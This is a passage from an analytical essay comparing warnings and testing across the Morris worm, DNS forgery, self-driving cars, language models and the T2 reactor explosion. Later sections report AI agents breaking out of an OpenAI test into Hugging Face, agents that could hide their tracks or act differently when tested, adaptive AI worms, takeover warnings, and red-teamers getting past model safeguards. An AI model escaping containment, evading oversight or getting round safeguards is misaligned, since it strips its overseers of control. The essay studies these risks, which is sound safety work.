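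Other warnings concerned the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Many protocols accepted a sender's identity without checking it. In 1985, Robert Morris, a student working at Bell Labs, described how an outsider could fake a connection from a trusted machine by guessing a number that rose at a predictable rate. Steven Bellovin, also of Bell Labs, covered this attack in a 1989 survey of such weaknesses, along with false announcements of routes and forged answers from name servers, the computers that look up the numeric address behind a name like example.com. An intruder used the number-guessing attack against the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura in December 1994. In April 1997, a small Virginia company's router wrongly announced itself as the best route to much of the internet and drew in traffic that it could not deliver. That July, Eugene Kashpureff used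 false name-server data to divert visitors from the official registry of domain names to his own site.

A name server accepts an answer only if it carries the same number as the question, and there are 65,536 possible numbers. If an attacker can send 100 forged answers before the real one arrives, the chance of a match is about 1 in 655. Engineers had thought this fairly safe, because the server then remembers the real answer, often for a day, and the attacker has to wait before trying again. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky realised that an attacker could ask about names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com, and try again at once. A forged answer to any of these questions could hijack the whole of example.com, and after about 450 attempts the attacker has an even chance of success.

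Kaminsky told the software vendors before the public, and they released a joint fix on 8 July 2008. The fix made servers also send each question from a port chosen at random from roughly 64,000, which raised the number of attempts an attacker needed from 450 to nearly 30 million. Details of the flaw leaked within two weeks, and working attack code followed within days.

The harm from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, also came before the warning. In 1989, the biologist Joseph Popp posted thousands of floppy disks that claimed to offer information about AIDS. A program on the disks hid the recipient's files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. In 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how an extortionist could use modern encryption to keep victims from recovering the key from the program. Ransomware became a large trade only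 after 2013, when the gang behind CryptoLocker combined this kind of encryption with payment in Bitcoin.

Warnings about social platforms are harder to match with harms. In 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who filter their own news would split into hostile groups, and researchers still disagree about how far that happened. In 2018, United Nations investigators reported that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya the year before. Sunstein had not described anything like this, though someone else may have.

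| Hazard | Early written warning | Serious case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Ware's task force, 1970 | Crashes and a stolen password, 1973; espionage, 1986 | 3 or 16 years |
| Flooding with messages | Memo on "junk mail", 1975 | ARPANET outage, 1980 | 5 years |
| Unwanted advertising | Denning, 1982, after a first case in 1978 | Mass advertising, 1994 | 12 years |
| Self-spreading programs | Shoch and Hupp, 1982 | Morris worm, 1988 | 6 years |
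| Faked connections | Morris, 1985; Bellovin, 1989 | Attack on Shimomura, 1994 | 9 years |
| False routes | Bellovin, 1989 | Virginia router, 1997 | 8 years |
| Forged name-server answers | Bellovin, 1989 | Registry diversion, 1997 | 8 years |
| Fast forgery of those answers | Kaminsky, 2008 | Attack code, 2008 | Weeks |
| Ransomware | Young and Yung, 1996, after a first case in 1989 | CryptoLocker, 2013 | 17 years |
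| Harm from social platforms | Sunstein, 2001, a loose match | Myanmar, 2017 | 16 years |

The gaps depend heavily on what counts as serious. For break-ins, the gap could be 3 years or 16. Someone may also have had the same ideas earlier without publishing them.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, who had written the 1985 warning and was now a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* by Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, the program ran only on Sun 3 and VAX machines using a version of the Unix operating system, and had several ways into them. Purdue's own machines were among those infected.

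The worm entered some computers through sendmail, the program that delivered most Unix email. Sendmail's debugging mode let a sender put commands in place of the recipient's address, and many sites had left the mode on. The worm also exploited a small program that answered questions about a computer's users. The program set aside 512 bytes for each question, and the worm sent 536, so the excess overwrote part of the program's memory and made the machine run the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, trying the user's account name, first name, last name and account name spelled backwards, and then a list of 432 words. Metcalfe had warned about easily guessed passwords fifteen years earlier. Some sites told Spafford that the worm quickly guessed over half their passwords.

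Morris's aim is less clear. Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30* repeats the usual account, that he meant to gauge the size of the internet and do no harm. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said he wanted to show that security was inadequate. Either way, he wanted the program to go unnoticed and tried to limit it to one copy per machine.

When a new copy of the worm found an older one on the same machine, one of the two was supposed to quit. A system administrator could have made new copies quit by running a decoy that always posed as another copy, so Morris made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running. According to the court, he expected these copies to disappear when people restarted their machines, which they did every week or two, but he underestimated how often the worm would attack the same machine.

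Spafford's timeline gives an idea of how badly the limit on copies failed. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts in seven and a half hours, or 30 an hour. If they had all succeeded, the one in seven copies set never to quit would have numbered about 32 by the end of that period. At the same rate, about 5,000 attempts a week, there would have been 720 within a week. Leaving only one a week would have required about seven attempts a week. Copies that were supposed to quit also finished some of their password guessing first, and copies on a busy machine often failed to detect each other, so the limit worked worst on the most heavily infected machines.

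Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, adds that Morris had no way to trace the worm's progress or control it. His worm had no equivalent of Shoch and Hupp's emergency message. When Morris realised what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. The network was so jammed that the message took well over 24 hours to get through.

Most accounts say the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later recalled that the figure came from someone's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and the worm had infected 10 per cent of them. Spafford wrote only of "thousands", and Orman says at least one in 20, which would be 3,000. Nobody combined the records of individual sites into a proper count. The estimate is probably right only to within a few thousand.

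A jury convicted Morris of computer fraud in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Defense Department's research agency paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), it began with four part-time staff, some of whom had no background in security. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no such team.

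### Why the warnings did not lead to fixes

David Clark, one of the internet's main architects, published an account of its design priorities in August 1988, about three months before the Morris worm. The basic aim was to connect existing networks. Clark then listed seven further goals in order of importance. The first was to keep the network working when parts of it failed, and the last was to keep track of who used its resources. Security was not on the list. Clark explained that the order reflected military needs, and that designers of a commercial network would have put accounting near the top.

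These priorities made the warnings hard to act on. Postel had suggested that a computer should be able to tell the network to stop delivering messages from a particular sender. The switches would have needed to keep a list of blocked senders for every computer, and he left open how they would do it. Connecting a new computer was easy partly because the network did so little checking.

The people who did the work of fixing a hole were often not those who benefited. When a university closed the hole in sendmail, its own staff did all the work, but its neighbours were protected too. Spafford reported that most system administrators knew little about the program and were unwilling to touch it. The worm could cause an overflow by sending 536 bytes because a function called "gets" reads input without checking its length. Experienced programmers knew the function was dangerous, but the committee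 standardising C kept it in the 1989 standard and removed it only in 2011.

Secrecy also delayed some fixes. Ware's report was classified. Bellovin finished a paper in 1990 on breaking into computers through name servers but withheld it until 1995 because he didn't know how to fix the weakness it described. Publishing it sooner would have alerted attackers, but the delay meant that few people were looking for a fix.

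Even an incident as serious as the worm changed less than one might expect. Orman counted at least 80 research papers on overflows of this kind in the fifteen years after it, but CERT's database held at least 200 reports of them, and the Blaster worm was spreading as she wrote. Firewalls, which block unwanted connections, became almost universal, but companies had started work on them before 1988, mostly for other reasons.

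The response to Kaminsky's flaw went better because a handful of vendors made most name-server software. They could write a fix in private and release it together. The fix also protected the servers of the people who had to install it.

### Hindsight

Hindsight can easily make the internet's builders look wiser or more careless than they were. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal. Those who knew how it ended judged that outcome more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Someone who already knows about spam will likewise read Postel's title with that outcome in mind.

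A fair count would include the warnings that did not come true. In 1995, Metcalfe predicted that the internet would suffer a catastrophic collapse in 1996, but it didn't. Schneier's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* discusses an essay by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who observes that the world has suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes that people have often warned of. He thinks improvised fixes have mostly been enough. This is evidence against taking every warning at face value, though heeding warnings may have prevented some catastrophes.

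Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether this warning will prove right, like Bob Metcalfe's 1973 warning about weak network security, or wrong, like his later prediction that the internet would collapse in 1996, but it will probably be clear by 2028.

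Naming a hazard is also much easier than estimating its size. Shoch and Hupp had described a runaway worm, and a novel by John Brunner had imagined one in 1975. But Spafford told Dark Reading's *25 Years After* that not many people had thought about the potential for something like the Morris worm. Orman explains that existing models of how programs spread were based on how often people exchanged software. Many people therefore assumed that a computer connected only by email was safe, but sendmail was one of the worm's ways in. Someone who had read everything published about worms in 1987 still could not have known whether one would infect fifty machines or five thousand.

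A warning does not ensure that anyone acts on it. A system administrator in 1987 had a small budget and a long list of possible problems, of which a worm was only one. The failure to fix passwords is harder to excuse, because people had been breaking in that way since at least 1973 and a remedy was cheap.

### Time to correct

The sixth condition held for the internet because small failures came first and left years to make corrections. People often used that time poorly, but slow correction was survivable, mainly because so little depended on the network.

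Azhar (2026) notes in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that in 1988 most businesses and households were not connected to the internet, and the World Wide Web did not exist. The worm made computers unusable but left their files alone, so people could switch them off and repair them. The military cut its network off from the rest for nearly a day. Researchers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within twelve hours, and a team at MIT had reconstructed the whole program 36 hours after its release. They could do this because every copy of the worm was the same, so a defence worked out at one university worked at all of them.

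The time available to respond to attacks shrank as the internet grew. In 2002, researchers showed how a worm might infect millions of computers, possibly faster than people could respond. The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims within about ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched its systems. Most banks would find it much harder to disconnect now.

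In a September 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called the Morris worm "a good analogy for what might be about to happen". They think AI agents may soon make large-scale attacks possible, though they say nobody can be certain. Most cybercriminals use simple methods, and the difficulty of making money from a break-in holds them back. Morris was not trying to make money, so this would not have held him back.

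The worm also fits their continuity hypothesis, that the dangers of AI will show themselves gradually. They argue that AI agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. In July 2026, for example, some agents broke out of an OpenAI test and into the company Hugging Face. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. These admissions matter for the sixth condition, because an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it before the danger grows.

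The most important weakness of the analogy is that people noticed the worm partly by luck. Morris meant it to be invisible, but administrators found it within hours because his one-in-seven rule overloaded their machines. With a ratio of one in ten thousand, it might have run unnoticed for weeks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, makes a similar point about AI in a passage quoted by The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She is not sure there will be another warning as clear before it is too late, because future agents could cover their tracks better.

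An AI worm might also be harder to stop. Patching a known set of flaws can halt an ordinary worm, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes one that works out a separate attack for each computer it targets. Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit that studies AI security, told Fortune (*A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff*, 2026) that even generic models anyone can download are now good enough at finding flaws to run such a worm. He called it a wake-up call, as the Morris worm was, though what happened after the Morris worm is not entirely reassuring.

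CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* reports two main reasons why some computer scientists doubt that it could. The internet's many networks use equipment that runs different software, and AI needs a great deal of computing power, which is scarce. Variety helped in 1988, when the worm could run on only two families of machine, but it would help less against a program that adapts to each one. The worm that Guan and colleagues describe avoids part of the shortage by running its model on computers it has already broken into. Most office computers could not run a large model well, though, so the shortage would still slow it down.

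AI might also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, but people must still install the patches. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that leading models already find and exploit flaws faster than the world can fix them, and that rushing to patch can cause outages. The second claim is easier to believe, since a faulty update from a security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

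The sixth condition still holds for AI-driven attacks that people can see and repair, though with less time and more at stake, so the difference is one of degree. Governments and companies could regain some of that time by having response teams that already know each other and ways to operate offline for a week. These measures would not help with an attack that nobody noticed or a harm that nobody could undo. The condition would fail in those cases, which would make the difference one of kind. The Morris worm is a poor guide to them because people noticed it and could undo its harm.

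## Automated driving: testing against inputs that cannot be enumerated

The Morris worm got into some computers by sending a program a longer request than it had room for. The program had worked well enough on normal requests, and no programmer could have tested every possible one. Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their software has to handle whatever happens on a street. Their methods are a good test of the second condition, that behaviour on tested inputs predicts behaviour on untested ones.

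### Why size is not the problem

A function that takes two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to check them all. A thousand such machines could finish in seven months, but if the function took a third 32-bit number, they would need 2.5 billion years. Programs with three inputs are among the simplest, and people rely on them all the time.

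Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. Most of them are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. However, testers already cannot try every input to a program that takes three integers, so they are not much worse off with a larger input space. Size alone therefore cannot make language models different in kind. Self-driving cars have an even larger input space. The number of possible one-megapixel colour photographs, with three bytes for each pixel, is about 7.2 million digits long, and a self-driving car takes several photographs many times a second.

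Testing a small sample can still work if the system behaves similarly on similar inputs. Software that recognises a pedestrian in one photograph will usually recognise her in a slightly darker one, so engineers need not test every level of brightness. The sample also has to resemble real use. A million miles of driving in the Arizona sun is little evidence of how a car will drive in Boston in February.

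Sampling works much less well when someone is searching for inputs that cause failures. In 2018, researchers showed that a few black and white stickers could make image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco used a simpler method, putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis to make them stop. But few people try to confuse cars, and a car that stops for a cone is more of a nuisance than a danger.

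### Narrowing the streets and searching for surprises

Developers first narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is built to drive in. It might cover the mapped streets of one city at up to 35 mph, in any weather except snow and thick fog. If thick fog forms, the car has to detect it and stop somewhere safe. Even one street can produce endless situations, but the domain defines the conditions testers need to sample.

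A self-driving car can hurt someone even when every part works as designed. For example, its software might mistake a plastic bag for a rock and brake hard on a busy road. ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in car electronics, doesn't cover this problem, but ISO 21448, published in 2022, does. It deals with functional insufficiencies, where the design itself is not good enough for the situation.

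ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car waits | Low sun blinds the only camera facing forwards |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that the car would handle anyway | An odd situation that the car would mishandle |

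Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by redesigning the car, for example by adding radar, or by removing the scenario from the design domain. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching for hazardous scenarios with road tests, simulations and analysis of what might interfere with each sensor. Any scenario they find moves into the known hazardous area, where they can work on it. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that the unknown hazardous area is empty.

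Testers can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose they log 100,000 situations, and 50 kinds of situation turn up exactly once. A rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking puts the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind at about 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000. If the share of one-off situations falls as testing continues, new kinds are becoming rarer. The rule estimates only how often new kinds will appear, not how dangerous they will be.

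UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, requires a safety case. It has long lists of things the case must address, unless the developer can explain why an item doesn't apply, but it sets no number of test miles and no pass mark. Developers must also keep checking the case after launch. For example, if the case claims that the cars give way at crosswalks, the developer has to track how often they fail to, and a rate above the expected level means that part of the argument is wrong.

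### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600.

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off towards an empty crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then began to cross there against her signal, passing in front of the robotaxi first. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The software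 had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi, whose software had by then lost track of her. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If it had braked at that moment, it would have missed her. Instead it sped up slightly, braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran her over.

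The robotaxi stopped within two seconds. But the software had classified the crash as a side impact, and after a side impact it was supposed to pull over out of traffic. One twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, although one of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time. It might have gone on for 100 feet, but it stopped early because her legs were making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's own motion.

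The consultants who investigated found no hardware or software failure, so the crash was the kind ISO 21448 covers. Some Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". They had a point about that exact sequence, but each element of it was familiar. People cross against the lights and drivers hit them, and an object that vanishes just in front of a car may well be under it. Without ever imagining the Nissan, engineers could have written a rule that a car that has just hit something and can't find it should stay put until a person has looked. Like a fuse, such a rule applies whatever caused the problem. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again.

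Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to find out when the problem might recur. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, this took so long partly because the circumstances were so rare. In a document published by NHTSA, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. If each had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had such a collision about every three and a half months at the higher rate, or about every three years at the lower one.

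The crash also badly damaged Cruise, mostly because of what the company did next. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with one of its California regulators in January, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the day after the crash. In several of those briefings, staff played a video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Moving scenarios from unknown to known relies on companies reporting them.

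### How many miles are enough

The filing also says that this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. To see how much a clean record proves, suppose that a car has a probability F of killing someone in any one mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is at least as safe as some benchmark, we need enough miles that a fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would get through them without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

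(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F), which is very nearly 3 ÷ F.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the rule of three over n from the first section to the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

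This is a minimum that assumes the fleet kills nobody. One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies sold rides in them. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing the injury rate would take only a few million miles without an injury.

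Testing would take much longer in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. That is over a million years of testing for a single copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once. The hourly death rate with human drivers on American roads is nearly 3,000 times this failure rate, assuming cars average 25 mph.

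Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a shortcut in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extend the trend. One program they looked at still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix, but on only about one in 1,300 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but just finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running.

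The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. An experiment cannot show that versions are independent enough for aircraft, because the joint failures would be so rare that it might take a thousand years to see one.

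Aircraft have nevertheless relied on software for decades. Regulators ask manufacturers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and, in the most critical programs, to test every decision the code can make, rather than to measure the software's failure rate. People must be able to read the code to do this, so the second condition holds for aircraft mainly because engineers know the rules the software follows. Nobody can read a neural network this way, whether it drives a car or generates text.

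### Waymo's record

Robotaxi companies can now approach RAND's mileage figure while carrying paying passengers. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

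Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers is more careful than most. Its own crash data come from the reports it must send to NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash data come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. Researchers can download the data and check the results, and the methods have been peer reviewed.

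The human crash figures are the less reliable half of the comparison. Police never hear of many crashes, so Waymo assumes, from a national study, that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the fall in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover. Some of Waymo's cars are empty between fares, with no passenger to injure, but this doesn't affect the count of airbag crashes, which fell by as much as injury crashes. These problems might change the figures by some percentage points, but they seem too small to explain a gap of this size.

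Waymo's safety record is weaker evidence about other places. Its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), and none of its five areas gets much snow. The record also combines miles from all of Waymo's software versions, which makes it less informative about the latest one. Waymo says it has still not driven enough to show a difference in deaths. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would need over 40 years to reach RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles, though its fleet is growing.

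According to the same data, human drivers on Waymo's streets injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about an 18 per cent chance of driving five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. So even before the crash, Cruise's clean record did not show that its cars were safer than human drivers.

An average also may not show who gets hurt. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that people will not accept a system just because its net failure rate is low, since it may, for example, shift danger from one group to another or drive in ways that we would call negligent in a person. So far, Waymo's figures show no shift in danger from passengers to pedestrians. The figures are less useful for judging negligence, because crash statistics don't include a car that speeds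 up towards a woman in a crosswalk and just misses her.

Waymo uses all this to check its safety case after the fact, and uses the safety case to decide whether new software is ready. So for cars, the second condition holds within the design domain, though at great expense. It holds less well in each new kind of city until the company has driven there for a while.

### Language models: the missing design domain

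A language model has a design domain only if someone defines one for it. For a general chatbot, the domain is whatever people type. The government pilot that used GPT-4o to score bids had a narrower one because its inputs were all tender documents. A railway could limit its chat assistant's domain by training a filter to reject questions that aren't about trains. But this boundary would be less reliable than a car's. A car can check its position against a map, whereas the filter is usually another AI model, and it would have to classify messages like "I've missed the last train and I feel like ending it all", which is partly about trains.

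Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, place AI systems on a scale by how much of the work the AI does. At one end are self-driving cars, where AI handles perception and conventional engineering surrounds it. Engineers treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check its outputs with separate software while the car is running. At the other end are general-purpose assistants, where it is hard even to say what a correct answer would be. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers should stop trying to make such models safe from the inside and concentrate on the checks around them. Their paper is a two-page position statement without experiments. One weakness of the approach, which they partly acknowledge, is that checking one AI's output often requires another AI. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the two will sometimes fail on the same inputs,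 particularly if they were trained on similar text.

They also say that language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", which affects how much testing can improve them. In the program Butler and Finelli described, a few bugs caused nearly all the failures, so five more fixes cut the failure rate more than a thousandfold. Suppose instead that a model has a million defects, each of which shows up in one request in a billion. Together they cause one request in a thousand to fail, and fixing five of them leaves that rate almost unchanged. A real model falls in between, since some of its faults are common and further training can reduce many at once. But the more its failures are spread across rare defects, the less its developers gain by fixing them one at a time.

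In 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, published a method that makes it easier to estimate how often rare failures happen. It resembles the way engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. For each test request, the researchers calculate the probability, however small, that the model will produce a given harmful answer. The highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to a much larger number of requests. Their forecasts held up for as many as a thousand times more requests than they had tested. A test of 700,000 requests could therefore, in principle, forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among the 700 million weekly requests imagined in the first section.

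In another paper, from 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated the chance that small language models would produce particular outputs too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. They got the best results by choosing inputs likely to trigger the output and then correcting for that choice. Butler and Finelli's warning applies to both papers, since nobody can check a forecast far beyond the range where failures are common enough to count. The methods also assume that test requests resemble real ones and that the model does not recognise a test and behave differently. Developers can make test requests more realistic by sampling real conversations, but people keep finding new uses for the models.

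### When people search for the failures

Neither method gives much evidence of how a model behaves when a user is trying to make it misbehave. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had examined. This was getting harder, though. The time experts needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

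Long searches that find nothing are not conclusive either. Specialists spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of an Anthropic safeguard without finding a general way past it. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version, and in about a week one participant found a general way past it.

Security engineers have long measured protection by how much effort it takes to defeat. Underwriters Laboratories, which published UL 4600, rates some safes by whether they can resist an expert with tools for 15 or 30 minutes. The institute's hours are a similar measure, and probably a more useful one here than a failure rate. But a burglar has to spend that time again on each new safe, while anybody can copy a prompt that someone else has found. A model that takes an expert seven hours to break is therefore protected only until someone shares the prompt. A developer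 that runs the model on its own servers may then notice the prompt and block it, but nobody can block it on every copy of an open-weight model.

For a model with a defined task and users who mean no harm, the second condition holds about as well as it does for cars, and the difference is one of degree. The condition fails for a public chatbot under attack, and more tests of the same kind won't restore it, because attackers don't draw their prompts from the testers' sample. That makes the chatbot different in kind from a car. It is less clearly different in kind from ordinary software, which attackers also search for weaknesses. But a programmer could have closed the hole that the worm used by adding one check on the length of the question, which would have stopped every overlong question. Developers of language models don't yet have repairs like that. Until they do, it is safer to assume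 that somebody will get past the safeguards, and to decide accordingly what the model may know and which tools it may use.

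## The T2 Laboratories explosion: a hazard that came with scale-up

Waymo can test its software in the same cars and on the same streets that its passengers will use. Chemists developing a new process usually start with a flask, because trying an unfamiliar reaction in a full-size tank could kill people. They then have to predict how thousands of times more of the mixture will behave. This relies on the third condition, that small-scale behaviour, together with theory, predicts large-scale behaviour. T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, relied on small-scale results without the theory, and its factory exploded in December 2007.

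### From a flask to a factory

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents. Two years later, a distributor asked them to make MCMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol. Neither founder had worked with reactive chemical processes before, according to *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on the explosion. They waited two years before agreeing.

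The chemist worked mainly from patents from the 1950s and 1960s and made about 110 batches in a one-litre glass reactor. The mixture sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2 then bought a used 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor and began using it without trying any size in between.

In the first of three steps, workers loaded the reactor with sodium metal, a hydrocarbon and a solvent called diglyme. They heated the mixture until the sodium melted and reacted with the hydrocarbon. The first full-size batch, in January 2004, gave off unexpected heat, so the owners added cooling to this step. The fifth batch ran out of control for a time, and the tenth also overheated. T2 kept changing the recipe without finding the cause, and after the eleventh batch it told investors that the plant was working. In July 2005, it increased the batch size by a third, so the same vent and water supply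 had to handle a third more heat. The Board found no record of any new safety analysis.

Each time a batch overheated at T2, the operators regained control with more cooling, which may have looked like proof that the cooling was good enough. In *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), the transcript of a U.S. Chemical Safety Board public meeting, lead investigator Robert Hall said that the owners had "normalized that deviation". He compared them to NASA, which kept launching space shuttles after seals failed, until it lost the Challenger.

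By December 2007, T2 had made 174 batches without an explosion. By the rule of three, the chance of an explosion was therefore below about 1.7 per cent a batch (3/174), with 95 per cent confidence. T2 was then making three batches a week, so a risk just under that limit would have meant two or three explosions a year.

### The explosion

On 19 December, T2 started batch 175. At about 182°C, the operator would normally have turned on the cooling, which let city water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and carried off heat. This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 p.m., the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. The engineer came back, warned workers to get away because he expected a fire, and returned to the control room to help. At 1:33 p.m., the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer,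 the operator and two other workers, and threw debris up to a mile away. It also injured 32 people, including 28 who worked at nearby businesses.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board never established exactly why the cooling failed. A valve may have stuck, or mineral scale from the water may have blocked a pipe. Any one such fault could have stopped the cooling, because T2 had no backup ready to use and repaired parts of the system only after they broke.

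To find out what had happened inside the reactor, the Board paid a laboratory to repeat the first step with about 50 grams of T2's mixture. The reactor had held more than six tons. The intended reaction took place at about 177°C. Above 199°C, the sodium also began to react with the solvent, violently enough to burst the test cell. The pressure rose by more than 500 pounds per square inch (psi) every second. At that rate, the pressure would take about nine seconds to climb from 400 psi, where T2's emergency vent opened, to the 5,000 psi at which the investigators think the reactor burst. This agrees with their estimate that the explosion came within ten seconds of the vent opening.

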